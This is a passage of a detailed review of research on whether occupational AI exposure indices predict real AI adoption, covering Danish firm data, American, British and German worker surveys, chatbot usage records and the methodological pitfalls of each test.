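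Researchers could also use Danish firms to test the Global Automation Atlas without relying on differences in national income. They could score each firm twice, once with the Atlas labels for Denmark and once with those for the United States. If the Danish labels predicted the firms' AI adoption better, naming the country would have added real information about work in Denmark.

### Exposure or education?

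Firms with exposed workforces also tend to employ more graduates and keep more of their records digitally. In the Danish survey, graduates make up 47% of the workforce at firms that use core AI and 28% at firms that don't. An index could therefore predict adoption just because it picks out firms with many graduates.

The exposure test controls for firm size and the share of blue-collar workers, but not for education or digital maturity. The blue-collar share captures the split between factory and office staff, but not differences among office staff, such as those between engineers and receptionists.

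The study's other models suggest that these omissions could account for most of the apparent effect. Core AI adoption is about 8 points higher in firms that score one standard deviation higher on an index of digital record-keeping, and about 5 points higher where the graduate share is one standard deviation (30 percentage points) higher. If, for illustration, we assume that a firm one standard deviation more exposed is typically half a standard deviation higher on both measures, these differences would account for about 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 of the 8.9 points credited to the best index.

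British data on individual workers suggest a smaller reduction. Henseke and colleagues found that the link between exposure and reported AI use fell by about a third, from 0.226 to 0.149, once they accounted for workers' use of three other workplace technologies.

The tests on robots and other technologies were meant to rule out that the indices merely identify firms that like new technology. Reassuringly, no index had a significant positive link with either outcome. (The paper reports no predictive power for robots, but the 2018 index of Felten and colleagues has a significant negative link with them.) But the share of graduates doesn't significantly predict the use of these other technologies either, so an index that measured only graduate employment would pass the same test.

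As with national income, controlling for education may remove a real part of exposure, since graduates do much of the writing, analysis and programming that AI can help with. The index would still need to predict adoption better than the share of graduates alone. Researchers could test this by putting each firm's 2015 graduate share into the same model, first in place of the exposure score and then alongside it. Digital maturity is harder to control for because the survey measured it at about the same time as adoption, and a firm may have digitised its records to use AI.

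### Adopting firms and shrinking industries

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study from Denmark's central bank, links a separate official survey of firms' technology use to monthly pay records. It reports that the share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, almost entirely because of tools that generate text and code.

Danish firms that adopted AI employed more people in exposed occupations. The pattern closely matched a 2023 index by Felten and colleagues that focuses on generative AI. This is the closest the Danish evidence comes to a test of generative AI, and it suggests that language-focused indices are worth testing again. But the comparison is a simple one between occupations, and the match could partly reflect adopters' larger size and more educated staff.

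The bank's economists then followed firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its own earlier trend. Relative to firms that reported no AI use, employment at adopters was about 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. The whole decline came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees, and it occurred because they hired less, not because more employees left. At adopters, employment in exposed occupations fell 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the decline, since firms choose whether to adopt it and may have been planning other changes too.

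Employment also fell in AI-exposed industries as a whole, but adoption accounts for only about a quarter of the link between an industry's exposure and its job losses. As a simplified example, suppose that adopters shrink by 4 percentage points more than other firms in their industry, and that they employ half the workers in an exposed industry and a tenth of those in a less exposed one. Adoption can then explain a gap of (0.5 − 0.1) × 4 = 1.6 points between the industries. If the exposed industry shrinks by 6.4 points more, the other 4.8 points must have another source, such as weak demand that affects adopters and non-adopters alike.

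Bonin and colleagues attribute the remaining three quarters to exposed industries having more firms that were shrinking anyway. That may understate the role of AI. If adopters win customers from firms that don't use AI, those firms' losses also result from adoption, but the calculation doesn't count them as such.

*Prompting Change* (2026), a set of slides that the same economists presented in June, defines an industry's exposure as the share of its workers employed by firms that went on to adopt AI in 2023. An "exposed industry" here is therefore one with high adoption by this measure, rather than one with a high task-based score. The slides also attribute the industry results mainly to "always-adopters" and show employment growing at firms that never adopted AI. That is hard to reconcile with a decline shared by all firms, so the division between a quarter and three quarters may change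 as the work develops.

### Using exposure in place of adoption

Many studies of firms have no data on who uses AI, so they use exposure instead. In the 2023 version of *AI Unboxed and Jobs*, more exposed firms had more demand for highly skilled white-collar workers and less for blue-collar workers. A later policy brief by Engberg, Görg and colleagues found no detectable effect of exposure on total employment, though exposure was still associated with a shift towards more skilled staff.

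The Danish validation shows why such a study might miss a large effect of adoption. If exposure affects employment only by making adoption more likely, then

effect of exposure = effect of exposure on adoption × effect of adoption

Suppose adopting AI cuts a firm's employment by 11%, and a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raises the probability of adoption by 8.9 percentage points. The more exposed firm would then have about 1% lower employment on average (0.089 × 11%). A study could easily miss a difference that small and wrongly conclude that AI adoption has no effect on jobs.

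The same formula can show when a result is too large for adoption to explain. If a study found employment 5% lower for each standard deviation of exposure, adoption would have to cut employment by 56% to account for it. Exposed firms would more likely be shrinking for other reasons, as seems to be true of most of the industry-level decline in Denmark.

Some researchers use exposure as an instrument for adoption. They keep only the part of adoption that exposure predicts, in the hope that this part is unrelated to a firm's other plans. This requires exposure to predict adoption strongly. A common rule of thumb is that the first-stage F-statistic, which measures the strength of the prediction, should be at least 10. In the Danish test, it was 7.7 for the best index and below 3.3 for the other four. Even a strong instrument would give misleading results if exposure affected firms in other ways,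 for example because their graduate staff had become more expensive.

The Canadian study, *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026), argues that its exposure measure is unlikely to reflect later changes in productivity, because it uses each firm's occupations from 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT. Measuring exposure early prevents later adoption from influencing the measure, but it can't show that the exposed firms went on to adopt AI, or that without AI they would have developed like less exposed firms in the same industry.

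Exposure and adoption can have opposite effects on employment. Hampole and Papanikolaou found that demand fell for exposed occupations, but that growth at AI-adopting firms offset much of the loss. In their model, the spread of exposure across tasks also matters. If AI takes over a few of a worker's tasks, the worker can spend more time on the rest, but has less room to shift if the same average exposure is spread evenly. A firm's average exposure score does not capture this difference.

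Measuring adoption directly avoids some of these problems, but adopters are not typical firms. In *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025) found that French adopters were larger and more productive than other firms. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues tried to address this by assigning European firms the adoption rates of similar American ones. They estimated that AI raised labour productivity by 4% and found no harm to employment. This method uses evidence of what comparable firms did instead of ratings of what AI could do, but it fails if something else affected the same kinds of firm in both Europe and America.

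Another approach is to compare users and non-users whose jobs are similarly exposed. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, by Humlum and Vestergaard, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to pay records up to December 2024. It found no effect on earnings or hours, either for workers who used chatbots or for firms that adopted them. This conflicts less with the central bank's results than it seems to, because a firm can hire fewer people without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff. The bank's data also cover almost another year, during which the employment gap kept growing.

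## Do workers in exposed jobs use AI more?

In surveys in the United States, Germany and Britain, workers in more exposed jobs are more likely to use AI. In the United States, the best index explains about half of the variation in AI use between occupations, but less than a tenth of the variation between individual workers. Researchers disagree about whether the unexplained variation counts against the indices, since people may have good reasons not to use a tool that could save them time.

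### Six indices and one American survey

Bick and colleagues also tested exposure scores using their survey, which supplied the worker data in the earlier comparison with chatbot records. They pooled four survey rounds from August 2025 to May 2026 and calculated the share of workers in each occupation who use generative AI for their jobs. Among occupations with at least 20 respondents, the share ranged from 5.3% for animal caretakers to 87.3% for computer and information research scientists. They also calculated an adoption rate for each task.

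The table shows how much of the variation in these rates each index explains. It includes three versions of the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which give a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1 to tasks that AI could speed up only with additional software.

| Index | Variation explained across occupations | Variation explained across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues, AIOE | 52.9% | – |
| Eloundou and colleagues, full credit | 49.6% | 43.9% |
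| Eloundou and colleagues, half credit | 40.2% | 33.8% |
| Webb, AI patents | 22.8% | – |
| Eloundou and colleagues, no credit | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Suitability for machine learning (2018) | 0.6% | – |

Bick and colleagues summarise the range across occupations as 5% to 53%, which leaves out the 2018 index at the bottom of the table.

The AIOE came out before ChatGPT, so an index doesn't have to be new to predict who uses chatbots. How much credit an index gives for additional software matters more than its age. The right amount is partly a matter of definition, but full credit clearly works best for predicting use in 2025 and 2026. This may be because chatbots can now do by themselves much of what needed extra software in 2023. When Mouchel and colleagues wrote new rating instructions in 2026, they assumed an ordinary chatbot that could browse the web and work in office software.

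Random error in the survey explains little of the remaining variation. Occupations' adoption rates in November 2025 correlated at 0.80 to 0.84 with their rates in the other three rounds, so the averaging formula used earlier gives the pooled rates a reliability of about 0.95. Correcting for this would raise the share of variation the AIOE explains only from 53% to about 56%, though rates for the smallest occupations are noisier than this reliability suggests.

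### Occupations and individuals

The indices do much worse at predicting whether a particular worker uses AI. The AIOE explains 8.6% of the variation between workers, and the full-credit version of the 2023 ratings explains 8.1%.

No occupation index could do much better, because a worker's exact occupation explains only 17.6% of the variation in AI use between workers. Suppose two occupations are the same size, and 30% of workers use AI in one and 70% in the other. An index that gives them different scores explains all of the variation between the occupations. But it explains only 16% of the variation between workers, because the variance between the occupations is 0.2² = 0.04 and the variance between workers is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

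In the United States, more than 80% of occupations have AI adoption rates above 20%, but only about one in six has a rate above 70%, and no task has a rate that high. In most occupations, many workers use AI and many others with the same job title don't.

Results for individual tasks give less support to indices built up from tasks. Bick and colleagues tried to predict whether a worker uses AI for a particular task. The task itself explains 10.7% of the variation, slightly less than the worker's occupation (11.1%), while the task's exposure score explains only 2.8%.

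### Receptionists and machine repairers

To find the largest errors, Bick and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts each occupation's adoption rate from its full-credit exposure score. These are some of the occupations furthest from the line:

| Occupation | Predicted AI use | Actual AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
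| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |
| Computer and office machine repairers | 36% | 76% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |

Clerical workers use AI much less than their exposure scores predict. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have weaker computer skills or less reason to experiment, and that they often follow standard procedures or handle confidential records. The results for individual tasks fit the explanation about procedures and confidentiality. Only 8% of workers who check documents for accuracy or compliance use AI to do it, compared with a predicted 28%, and workers also use AI less than predicted to prescribe treatments and prepare medical documents.

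Bick and colleagues suggest that some occupations use AI more than predicted because workers who organise their own work can try new tools without asking anyone. This explanation fits chief executives and special education teachers, but laundry workers and shuttle drivers also use AI more than predicted. The survey didn't measure autonomy, so they couldn't use it to test the explanation.

The method also accounts for part of the list. Four occupations share the highest prediction in the published lists, 61%, which is probably what the line gives for the maximum exposure score. If so, the line must underpredict every occupation with an adoption rate above 61%, however accurate the index is. Small samples also make the adoption rates imprecise. With 20 respondents, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Construction equipment operators who join a paid online survey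 panel may also be unusually comfortable with computers.

The low rates for clerical work are harder to explain away, because several similar occupations all have large gaps in the same direction.

### A German model with costs and wages

If confidential records or low pay keep people from using AI, a better model of AI use should include these barriers. *Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) built such a model from a representative survey of German employees, linked to data on them and their workplaces. Its new index explained almost 60% of the variation in AI use between occupations, compared with 14% for exposure alone.

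The index relies on comparative advantage. An ordinary exposure score tells us whether AI is good at a task. Lindenlaub and colleagues ask whether AI is a better deal than the particular worker who does the task now. In simplified form, it pays to use AI when

AI's output / cost of using AI > worker's output / worker's wage

Suppose an employee earns €30 an hour and drafts ten letters an hour, so each letter costs €3. AI can draft 20 letters an hour and costs €40 an hour to use, including the cost of checking the results. Each letter then costs €2, so the employer saves money by using AI. If an equally fast employee earned €15 an hour, each letter would cost €1.50 without AI, and using AI would cost the employer more. An exposure score would be the same in both cases because AI is twice as fast as either employee.

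Lindenlaub and colleagues estimate the parts of this comparison in three steps:

1. They estimate how productive workers are at their tasks relative to their pay.
2. They convert existing exposure scores into estimates of how productive AI is at each task.
3. They work out the cost of using AI for each task from how much workers actually use it. If AI seems productive at a task but few people use it, the model infers a high cost.

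The new index and the exposure-only model give substantially different results for about 30% of workers.

### Is 60% against 14% a fair comparison?

The third step makes the comparison uneven, because the model uses adoption data to explain adoption. Suppose that data entry and copywriting have the same exposure score and the same ratio of productivity to pay, but 20% of workers use AI for data entry and 80% use it for copywriting. The model can fit both figures by assigning data entry a high cost and copywriting a low one. It would do this even if the actual costs were identical and the exposure score for data entry was wrong.

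The model can't fit each occupation independently, because it assigns costs to tasks and many occupations share tasks. If secretaries and lawyers both draft letters, the model must use the same cost for both. With a separate cost for every occupation, it could have explained 100% of the variation, so the figure of almost 60% reflects some constraint. The strength of that constraint depends on how many costs the model estimates and how many occupations it has to explain.

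The new index therefore needs a test on data not used to set the costs. Researchers could estimate the costs from some occupations and predict AI use in the others, or use the German costs to predict AI use in the United States.

Another test would be to compare the index with a simpler but equally flexible model that gives each task its own adoption rate and ignores wages and productivity. If that model explained 55% of the variation between occupations, most of the improvement would come from knowing which tasks people use AI for, and comparative advantage would add little.

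The 14% is also a low starting point, since the AIOE explains 53% in the American data without any information about costs or wages. The difference may reflect the choice of index, how each survey asks about AI, and timing, as the German survey took place in 2024, at least a year before the American rounds.

The theory may still be right, since cost and pay very likely affect who uses AI. But the increase from 14% to almost 60% reflects both a better theory and more numbers fitted to the outcome, and only a test on new data can separate the two effects.

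### What a new index adds in Britain

Henseke and colleagues tested whether their British index predicts AI use better than older indices do. Their 2023–24 survey asked workers whether they used software with AI. They compared workers 50 percentile points apart in exposure, such as at the 25th and 75th percentiles, after accounting for broad occupation group, education, age and other characteristics. They then added older indices to the same model.

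| Indices in the model | Difference in the probability of using AI |
|---|---|
| British index alone | 22.6 points |
| Plus five indices of earlier technologies | 22.0 points |
| Plus three generative AI indices from human judgements | 16.0 points |
| Plus GPT-4's ratings from Eloundou and colleagues | 15.4 points |

About two thirds of the association remains after adding all nine indices, which is good evidence of incremental validity. This result holds whichever of the nine language models supplies the ratings, with estimates ranging from 10.7 to 18.6 points.

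However, the British index also has the advantage of using each worker's own account of which activities matter in the job, while the older indices give everyone in an occupation the same score. A manager who writes reports all day and a manager who walks the factory floor can get different scores only on the British index. To separate this advantage from that of better AI ratings, researchers could average the British index by occupation before comparing it with the others, or apply the older ratings to each worker's own activities.

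The survey also asked about other technology. A worker whose job was half the ranking higher in exposure was 23.9 percentage points more likely to use information-sharing technology and 17.8 points more likely to use software that simplifies complex mental tasks. Use of automated machinery did not clearly differ. The index therefore distinguishes AI from machinery, but it predicts use of other office technology about as well as it predicts use of AI. Even so, most of the link between the index and AI use remains after accounting for workers' use of these other technologies.

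### Rising exposure predicts use better than high exposure

In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) built an index that changes as AI improves. They split O*NET tasks into 99,157 subtasks. Three language models rated how much time AI could save on each subtask, whether AI could complete it without a person, and whether a person would keep an advantage. The models did this for four stages of AI: machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models and AI agents.

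Dominski and colleagues compared the scores with adoption rates from the survey by Bick and colleagues, across 141 occupations:

| Measure | Correlation with AI use |
|---|---|
| Exposure to earlier machine learning | −0.01 |
| Exposure to chatbots | 0.40 |
| Exposure to reasoning models | 0.57 |
| Exposure to AI agents | 0.57 |
| Change from earlier machine learning to agents | 0.71 |
| Change from chatbots to reasoning models | 0.77 |
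| Eloundou and colleagues, full credit | 0.73 |
| Felten and colleagues, language-model version | 0.70 |

Changes in an occupation's exposure score predict AI use better than the level of the score does. This makes sense because the current score is the starting score plus the change since then, and the starting score has essentially no correlation with who uses generative AI. Subtracting it removes that irrelevant variation and leaves the part that generative AI contributed. The result also fits the Danish firm data, in which Pulito and colleagues found that an index of recent change best predicted adoption.

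The improvement is over the new index's own levels, with no clear gain over older indices. The change from earlier machine learning to agents, which Dominski and colleagues use in most of their analysis, has a correlation of 0.71, slightly below the 0.73 for the 2023 ratings. The highest correlation, 0.77, has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.69 to 0.83 by the usual formula, so it is not clearly better than the older indices either.

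The adoption rates are averages for 2025–26, so the test doesn't show that AI use grew fastest where exposure rose most. Present-day models rated all four stages from written descriptions, so the changes in exposure aren't historical records either. Their training data may include reports of which occupations took up chatbots, which would make their ratings of the later stages look more accurate than ratings made at the time would have been. The models' ratings also differed most on how much the agent stage adds. GPT gave the highest average scores for the first stage and the lowest for the last, and Claude did the reverse.

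### Tests against chatbot records

Chatbot records offer another test, though they have the problems already described. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel and colleagues compared exposure scores with Anthropic's occupation-level measure of Claude use across 756 occupations. That measure correlated at 0.640 with the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues and at 0.686 with the best version of the new index.

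Anthropic's "observed exposure" measure excludes tasks that scored below 0.5 in the 2023 ratings or appear fewer than 100 times in the Claude data. Anthropic then multiplies each remaining task by a factor between 0.5 and 1, depending on how far Claude automates the work, and averages the results across each occupation's tasks.

The rule that excludes low-rated tasks creates agreement even when the ratings contain no information about use. Suppose 80% of the tasks in one occupation and 20% in another score at least 0.5, and people use Claude for a random tenth of these tasks. Ignoring the last factor, the first occupation gets a usage score of 8% and the second 2%. The occupation with higher ratings appears to use Claude more, even though the ratings didn't affect which eligible tasks people chose. Some of the 0.640 must come from this rule, but the published figures don't show how much.

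The rule favours the 2023 ratings, which makes them harder to beat. But the index that beat them also had an advantage, because Mouchel and colleagues adjusted it to match Claude use for individual tasks. The result was the same when they left each occupation's own tasks out of the adjustment, so the index was not simply reproducing the data used to test it, although it was still fitted to the behaviour of Claude users in general. Without the adjustment, the correlation was 0.662, which is not significantly higher than 0.640.

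The new index is also no better at ranking occupations, with a rank correlation of 0.702 against 0.701. The improvement is in the spacing between scores, which matters only to someone who wants to know how much more exposed one occupation is than another.

The choice of yardstick can even change which version of the same ratings looks best. This table compares the 2023 ratings with Anthropic's measure and with the American worker survey:

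| Credit for tasks that need additional software | Correlation with Claude measure | Correlation with worker survey |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.511 | 0.212 |
| Half | 0.640 | 0.634 |
| Full | 0.582 | 0.704 |

The no-credit version of the ratings counts only tasks that a chatbot could speed up on its own, and many of these involve text. Chatbot records probably overstate AI use for text tasks because classifiers put so many conversations under general writing and editing. That could explain why the no-credit version agrees reasonably well with the Claude measure but poorly with workers' own reports.

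Henseke and colleagues avoided Anthropic's rule by using the shares of Claude conversations in 630 groups of related requests, which they matched to the 44 work activities in the British survey. Within an occupation, if one activity ranked higher than another in exposure by half the ranking, it ranked higher in Claude use by about a quarter of the ranking (a standardised estimate of 0.511). This result is stronger evidence than a correlation with the filtered measure. But it rests on only 44 activities, because each activity has the same Claude-use figure in every occupation, and it can't show which workers use Claude.

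The Atlas shows a similar pattern across 164 American work activities. Garg and colleagues compared its scores with each activity's share of work-related ChatGPT messages. The scores for transforming information, such as drafting or extracting text, came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.397. A related score, for work in which the AI itself does the drafting or summarising, reached 0.410. These parts of the Atlas best describe what ChatGPT does, so a closer match for robot work would have cast doubt on the scores.

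A correlation much higher than 0.4 would be surprising, because ChatGPT records are a rough measure of adoption. In the data from Bick and colleagues, even workers' own reports of AI use had a rank correlation of only 0.40 with ChatGPT records, though the two figures are not directly comparable because their list of activities was different.

### Should exposure predict adoption at all?

Eloundou and colleagues present exposure as a measure of what is technically feasible, so they don't treat low use of AI in an exposed job as an error. Narayanan and Kapoor, cited by Murugan and colleagues, list several bottlenecks that slow the spread of AI and may keep feasible uses rare. Dominski and colleagues want a measure that doesn't depend on the choices of workers and firms, but say it would be "of little value" if it didn't correlate with actual use.

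Bick and colleagues formalize the argument in a simple model. A worker uses AI for a task if the gain exceeds the cost. Part of the cost depends on the task, part depends on the worker, and part is specific to the combination of the two. A task's adoption rate is the share of workers whose cost is below the gain.

Suppose AI would save workers 30 minutes a week on each of two tasks, before counting the effort of using it. For the first task, that effort is equivalent to between 0 and 60 minutes a week, spread evenly across workers, so half of them use AI. The second task involves confidential records, which add 20 minutes for everyone. The range is then 20 to 80 minutes, and only a sixth of workers use AI. An accurate exposure index would give both tasks the same score, so it would be wrong about adoption for at least one of them.

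If costs were unrelated to exposure, exposed tasks would still have higher adoption on average. A weak correlation therefore means that exposed tasks tend to have higher costs, that costs vary enough to hide the effect of exposure, or that the exposure scores are wrong. Nobody has measured the costs separately, so a defender of an index can always explain low adoption among receptionists by saying they must face high costs, whether the index is good or bad.

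Some evidence suggests that workers' habits and circumstances affect AI use independently of their tasks. When Bick and colleagues predicted AI use for single tasks, the task explained 11% of the variation. Adding age, sex, race and education raised this to 13%, and allowing for each worker's general tendency to use AI raised it to 44%. A task-based score can't capture the difference between people who use AI for much of their work and those who use it for none.

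Experience may be one reason. Among AI users in the same occupation who do the same number of tasks, those who had already used AI six months earlier now use it for about 0.4 more tasks. This could mean that enthusiasts started earlier, so Bick and colleagues ran a second test based on how often other people use AI for the worker's other tasks. For example, someone whose job includes data analysis has an obvious reason to try AI. Within broad occupation groups, they estimate that using AI for 10 percentage points more of one's other tasks raises the chance of using it for a given task by about 5.5 points. The estimate assumes that, within these groups, people who like AI don't choose jobs with more data analysis, which may not be true.

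The no-credit version of the 2023 ratings, which counts only tasks that a chatbot can speed up alone, explains just 4.5% of the variation in AI use between occupations. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that costs explain most of the gaps. These tasks should be the cheapest to use AI for, because nobody has to buy or connect other software, so the index should predict use especially well if costs are the main obstacle. The ratings may be out of date, since they describe GPT-4 in 2023 and workers now have much better models. The rising correlations that Dominski and colleagues found for later stages of AI support this explanation. If it is right, the index is wrong about what AI can do now, even if its concept of exposure is sound.

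### What would separate cost from error

The two explanations predict different trends in AI use. Suppose an index gives receptionists and software developers similar scores, but 8% of receptionists and 79% of developers use AI. If prices and confidentiality rules are limiting receptionists' use, it should rise quickly as tools become cheaper and employers approve them for confidential records. If the index overrates what AI can do for receptionists, their use should stay far below developers' use even after these obstacles are gone.

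A fair test would require fixed exposure scores. If researchers updated them every year using models trained on text about recent AI use, the index would appear to improve even if the original ratings were wrong. The test would also need to account for rules that are unlikely to change. A legal ban on sharing patient records could keep AI use low for decades in a job where AI would save a lot of time. The most informative cases would be workplaces where such an obstacle suddenly disappears, for example when a hospital gives all its medical secretaries an approved tool. Timing their work before and after would show whether AI helps, which adoption data alone can't show.

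The evidence so far covers too short a period to be conclusive. In the British survey, predicted AI use among the most exposed fifth of workers rose from 31% in late 2023 to 47% in the first half of 2024, after accounting for age, education and other characteristics. Among the least exposed fifth, it fell from 9% to 7%. This pattern would be expected if the index measures where AI is useful, but it would also appear if people who already used a lot of office software took up AI first. The figures also don't show how AI use changed in the occupations where the index is least accurate.

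The American survey is better suited to this because it has adoption rates for each occupation. Researchers could compare predicted and actual use in 2025–26 and check whether the occupations furthest below the prediction catch up in later rounds. Some would appear to catch up by chance, since an occupation whose rate was underestimated in one small sample will usually have a higher one in the next. To avoid this, researchers could use one round to identify the gaps and a different round as the starting point for measuring growth.
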